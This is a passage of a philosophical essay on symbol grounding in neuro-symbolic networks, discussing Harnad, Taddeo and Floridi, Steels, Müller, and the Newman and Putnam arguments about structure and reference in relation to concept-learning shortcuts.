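One reply is that the network has done what Harnad required. The network he proposed learns names from a teacher's feedback, and he judged success by whether the system could identify and describe things, not by the source of the training signal. An extractor that reliably identifies red lights meets the identification requirement, and the rules can combine its symbols as Harnad combined "horse" and "stripes". With 21 driving concepts, it can describe very little, so it passes his test only in a narrow domain.

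The opposite reply is that the annotators supplied the meaning. If they had all labeled red lights "pedestrian", a network that reproduced their labels would have scored just as well. A network with a perfect score on BDD-OIA would likewise have learned the odd way that dataset's annotators used "person".

Each reply is partly right. The link between a red light and the network's output exists whether or not anyone interprets the output, but people set the standard for whether the output is correct. Marconato and colleagues give an example in which a programmer writes ten symbols for the left digit of a pair and ten for the right, and the trained network uses the first ten for the right digit. The network still identifies both digits, and its only mistake is that its symbols don't match the names the programmer had in mind. A merger is a different kind of failure because renaming the symbols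 can't undo it. Concept scores therefore measure both an ability of the kind Harnad wanted and agreement with a human convention.

### A condition that forbids borrowing

Taddeo and Floridi (2005), in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the complaint about borrowed meaning into a test, the zero semantical commitment condition. An artificial agent may start with computational, perceptual and other capacities, but its designers may not build in any meanings, and nobody who already understands the symbols may supply meanings from outside. The agent has to develop them by interacting with its surroundings. They applied the condition to eight proposed solutions, starting with Harnad's, and concluded that none met it. They accepted that such systems might work in practice, but objected that the designers had presupposed what they set out to explain.

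Taddeo and Floridi argue against Harnad using an imaginary robot with a camera that is supposed to arrive at the category "quadruped animal". If its network learns from labelled examples, whoever chose the examples and gave the feedback already had the category. If it learns without labels, its designers still have to build in some bias about which features matter, and someone has to check whether the resulting groups make sense. They raise the same objection to a simulation by Angelo Cangelosi, Harnad and colleagues. A network with a 49-unit artificial retina learned to categorise and name circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, then learned new words such as "symmetric" by combining them with names it already had. The new words were grounded in those earlier names, which a competent teacher had supplied.

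Concept supervision fails the condition for the same reason, since every annotation supplies a meaning from outside. Prototypes fail it too, because the condition rules out even a few annotations. Taddeo and Floridi considered a similar idea from the philosopher George Berkeley, in which one particular horse stands for all horses. They asked how the class of horses was formed, how one horse came to represent it, and what shows that the horse does so because it has four legs and not because it is white. With prototypes, a person chooses the example images, and the proof assumes that the network will group images by digit.

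Hand-written rules are harder to judge. Taddeo and Floridi allow purely syntactic resources, and the inference layer does not use the meanings of its symbols. But a programmer who understood roads decided how many symbols to use and which rules connect them, and people supplied the labels. The closest case in the review is CLARION, Ron Sun's system, which learns by trial and error from rewards. Taddeo and Floridi rejected it because the programmer had set its tasks, goals, rewards and punishments. A label such as "stop" plays the same role in training as those rewards. By this reasoning, even MNIST addition with a shared extractor fails the condition, although the network learns all ten digits without anyone labeling individual images. Proving that a task has no shortcuts therefore does not show that a system trained on it meets the condition.

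Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantical commitment condition may be impossible to meet. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that a symbol has meaning only if there is a right and a wrong way to use it, which requires an agent with goals. The condition seems to forbid both built-in goals and goals from outside. In 2007, Taddeo and Floridi proposed a solution in which an agent's symbols get their first meanings from internal states that go with its actions. Their example is a simple wall-following device, which they say has no goal. Müller replies that if following the wall counts as success, the device does have a goal. If it doesn't, the device is like a sunflower turning towards the light, which Taddeo and Floridi agree has no meanings.

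Children would probably fail the condition too, since they inherit some goals through evolution and learn words from adults who already understand them. Failing it is therefore weak evidence of a defect specific to neuro-symbolic systems.

In *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2009), Müller raised a related difficulty for the theory that the mind is a digital computer. He argued that if the mind computes with meaningful symbols, it must have had meanings from the start. If the symbols are meaningless, the mind has no thoughts about anything, and he held that it would need such thoughts to ground them. Training a concept extractor seems to count against the claim that grounding requires thoughts, because the gradient can attach a symbol to the digit 4 without the network having any thoughts about digits. Müller could answer that the engineer who chose the loss had those thoughts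 instead.

### Robots that invent their own words

Steels (2008) agreed in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that supervised learning does not solve the symbol grounding problem. He wrote that even when a robot learns its own method of recognising things, a human sets up its world, picks the examples and takes the concepts from an existing language. He still declared the problem solved, because his team had built robots that create both their own categories and their own words.

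In one experiment, 20 agents played a colour guessing game in pairs. Two robots walked to a table with several colour samples, and the speaker picked one. It looked for a category, defined as a region around a prototype colour, that fitted only that sample. If no category worked, it created a new prototype. It then said the word it associated with the category, or invented one from random syllables, such as "wabado". The hearer looked up its own category for the word and pointed to the sample that fitted. After a success, both agents strengthened the link between word and category and weakened competing links. After a failure, they weakened the link they had used. Successful words spread, and the group settled on a shared vocabulary.

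The agents succeeded almost every time. Agents that only practised telling samples apart, without naming them, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another because they had not communicated.

No programmer decided in advance what "wabado" should mean, so the agents cannot attach it to the wrong colour by that standard, but they can still misunderstand one another without noticing. If the speaker uses "wabado" only for blue and the hearer uses it for blue and green, they will succeed in every game in which the speaker picks a blue sample and there is no green one on the table. Steels's test checks only which sample the hearer points to, much as label supervision checks only the final answer. More varied samples would expose the difference in meaning. Steels says that the agents' categories become similar but never identical.

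Müller objects that the programmers defined success and chose the settings that made it possible, so he asks for whom it is a success. He also repeats Searle's comparison with a model of lactation, which produces no milk. In *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024) similarly argue, drawing on the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke, that careful engineering can make a system behave correctly even though the mechanism behind the behaviour is not the system's own. Their argument applies only partly to Steels's robots, which learned their categories and words but followed a programmed script for the game.

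Steels answered the comparison with milk by arguing that the use of symbols depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. His example is money, which kept working when the euro replaced the franc and the Deutschmark. His answer succeeds if meaning is more like money than milk, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Müller's question about success is harder for Steels to answer because he also wrote that something is meaningful if it is important in some way, such as for survival. The colour of a mushroom is meaningful to someone who has to avoid the poisonous ones. But a robot that confuses two colours only loses the game and adjusts some scores.

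Müller suggests dividing the symbol grounding problem in two, as David Chalmers did with consciousness. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables an agent to do. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, including the experience of understanding. Müller thinks only the easy problem is urgent. In later writing, Harnad similarly distinguished the ability to pick out what a symbol refers to from the conscious experience of meaning it. A network that predicts its concepts correctly has some of the abilities covered by the easy problem, but no concept score is evidence about the hard problem.

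### Structure without reference

Work on the easy problem still has to explain how a symbol comes to refer to one thing and not another. Philosophers noticed long ago that a description of structure alone does not determine what a symbol refers to. Two of their arguments are only analogous to reasoning shortcuts, since both are older than neuro-symbolic predictors and neither is about learning from labels.

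In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell claimed that we know only the structure of the external world. Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that, on this view, a scientific theory's observational terms keep their meanings but its theoretical terms become variables. The theory then states only that some properties and relations fit together, and fit the observations, in the way described.

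Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that a claim of this kind is nearly empty, because any collection with enough members has relations with the required structure. For example, one might claim that, among four objects, some relation links one of them to each of the other three and links no other pair. This is true of any four objects, because we can write a Latin letter on one and Greek letters on the rest, and "has a letter from a different alphabet" is then such a relation. Claims of this kind would leave only the number of objects to discover, yet we plainly need evidence to settle whether matter consists of atoms. Russell could not reply that he meant only the important relations, since on his theory we know nothing about them that would make one more important than another.

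Label supervision leaves the dashcam network in a similar position. It requires only two image features such that the car stops exactly when at least one is present. Red lights and pedestrians satisfy this, in either order, and so do "any reason to stop" and a feature that never occurs. An unrestricted network could even fit randomly assigned training labels by reporting a red light in every image labelled "stop" and nothing in the rest, so for such a network the rules provide almost no information about the images.

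Restricting the network changes this. Suppose three digit images appear in all three possible pairs, and every pair is labelled with the sum 1. A shared extractor, which assigns an image the same digit in every pair, cannot fit these labels. The three sums add up to 3, but their total must be twice the sum of the three digits, which is an even number. The engineer can justify the restriction because each image shows one digit. Russell had no comparable reason for excluding unwanted relations.

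Philosophers still disagree about what Newman showed. *Is Structure Not Enough?* defends Russell by arguing that Newman's argument does not establish that claims about structure are uninformative. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes a reading of the objection on which we know only how many objects there are from one on which we know how the objects are related but not which objects they are. The second reading is closer to the case where a system swaps pedestrians and red lights, since the system has the right structure but the wrong identities.

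Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, best known from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is an even closer parallel. Suppose there are only two people, and Ann is taller than Bob. Now suppose "Ann" refers to Bob, "Bob" refers to Ann, and "taller" means shorter. "Ann is taller than Bob" is still true, and so is every other sentence that was true before, if we reinterpret its other words in the same way. Putnam concluded that the truth of our sentences cannot determine what our words refer to.

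Putnam's rearrangement always works because it changes the predicates along with the names. If the rules are fixed, a swap of symbols goes undetected only when the rules are symmetric, as "or" and XOR are. Learned rules can change with the symbols, so the closest technical counterpart of his argument is the kind of renaming that Bortolotti and colleagues classify as harmless.

Many shortcuts also merge two things, which Putnam's rearrangement never does. And no further sentence could expose his reinterpretation, whereas the ambulance's emergency rule exposes the shortcut that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

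The largest difference is that a concept extractor has causal contact with its input. A pedestrian in the road changes the pixels, which change the output. An engineer can edit the pedestrian out of the picture and see which symbol responds. If the extractor has swapped the concepts for pedestrians and red lights, the "red light" symbol will respond, so that symbol does track something, even though it is the wrong thing. This counts against the idea that nothing determines what the symbol refers to. But causal contact doesn't prevent shortcuts, because every network that learned a shortcut from images had such contact.

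Putnam answered appeals to causation by arguing that the words in the sentence "words refer to what causes us to use them" are as open to reinterpretation as any others. His critics replied that the causal connection itself would fix reference, whatever anyone says about it. The editing test gives them some support, since the output changes regardless of how people understand the word "cause". But an output has many causes. The same symbol may depend on a pedestrian, on an upright shape and on a patch of dark pixels, and the engineer can separate these only by varying them one at a time. *A Relational Response to Newman's Objection to Russell's Causal Theory of Perception* (2013) goes further and argues that Newman's objection extends to every causal theory of perception. Even if the test did show that a symbol responds only to pedestrians, the network would contain no evidence that "red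 light" is the wrong name for it, because that depends on what the programmer meant.
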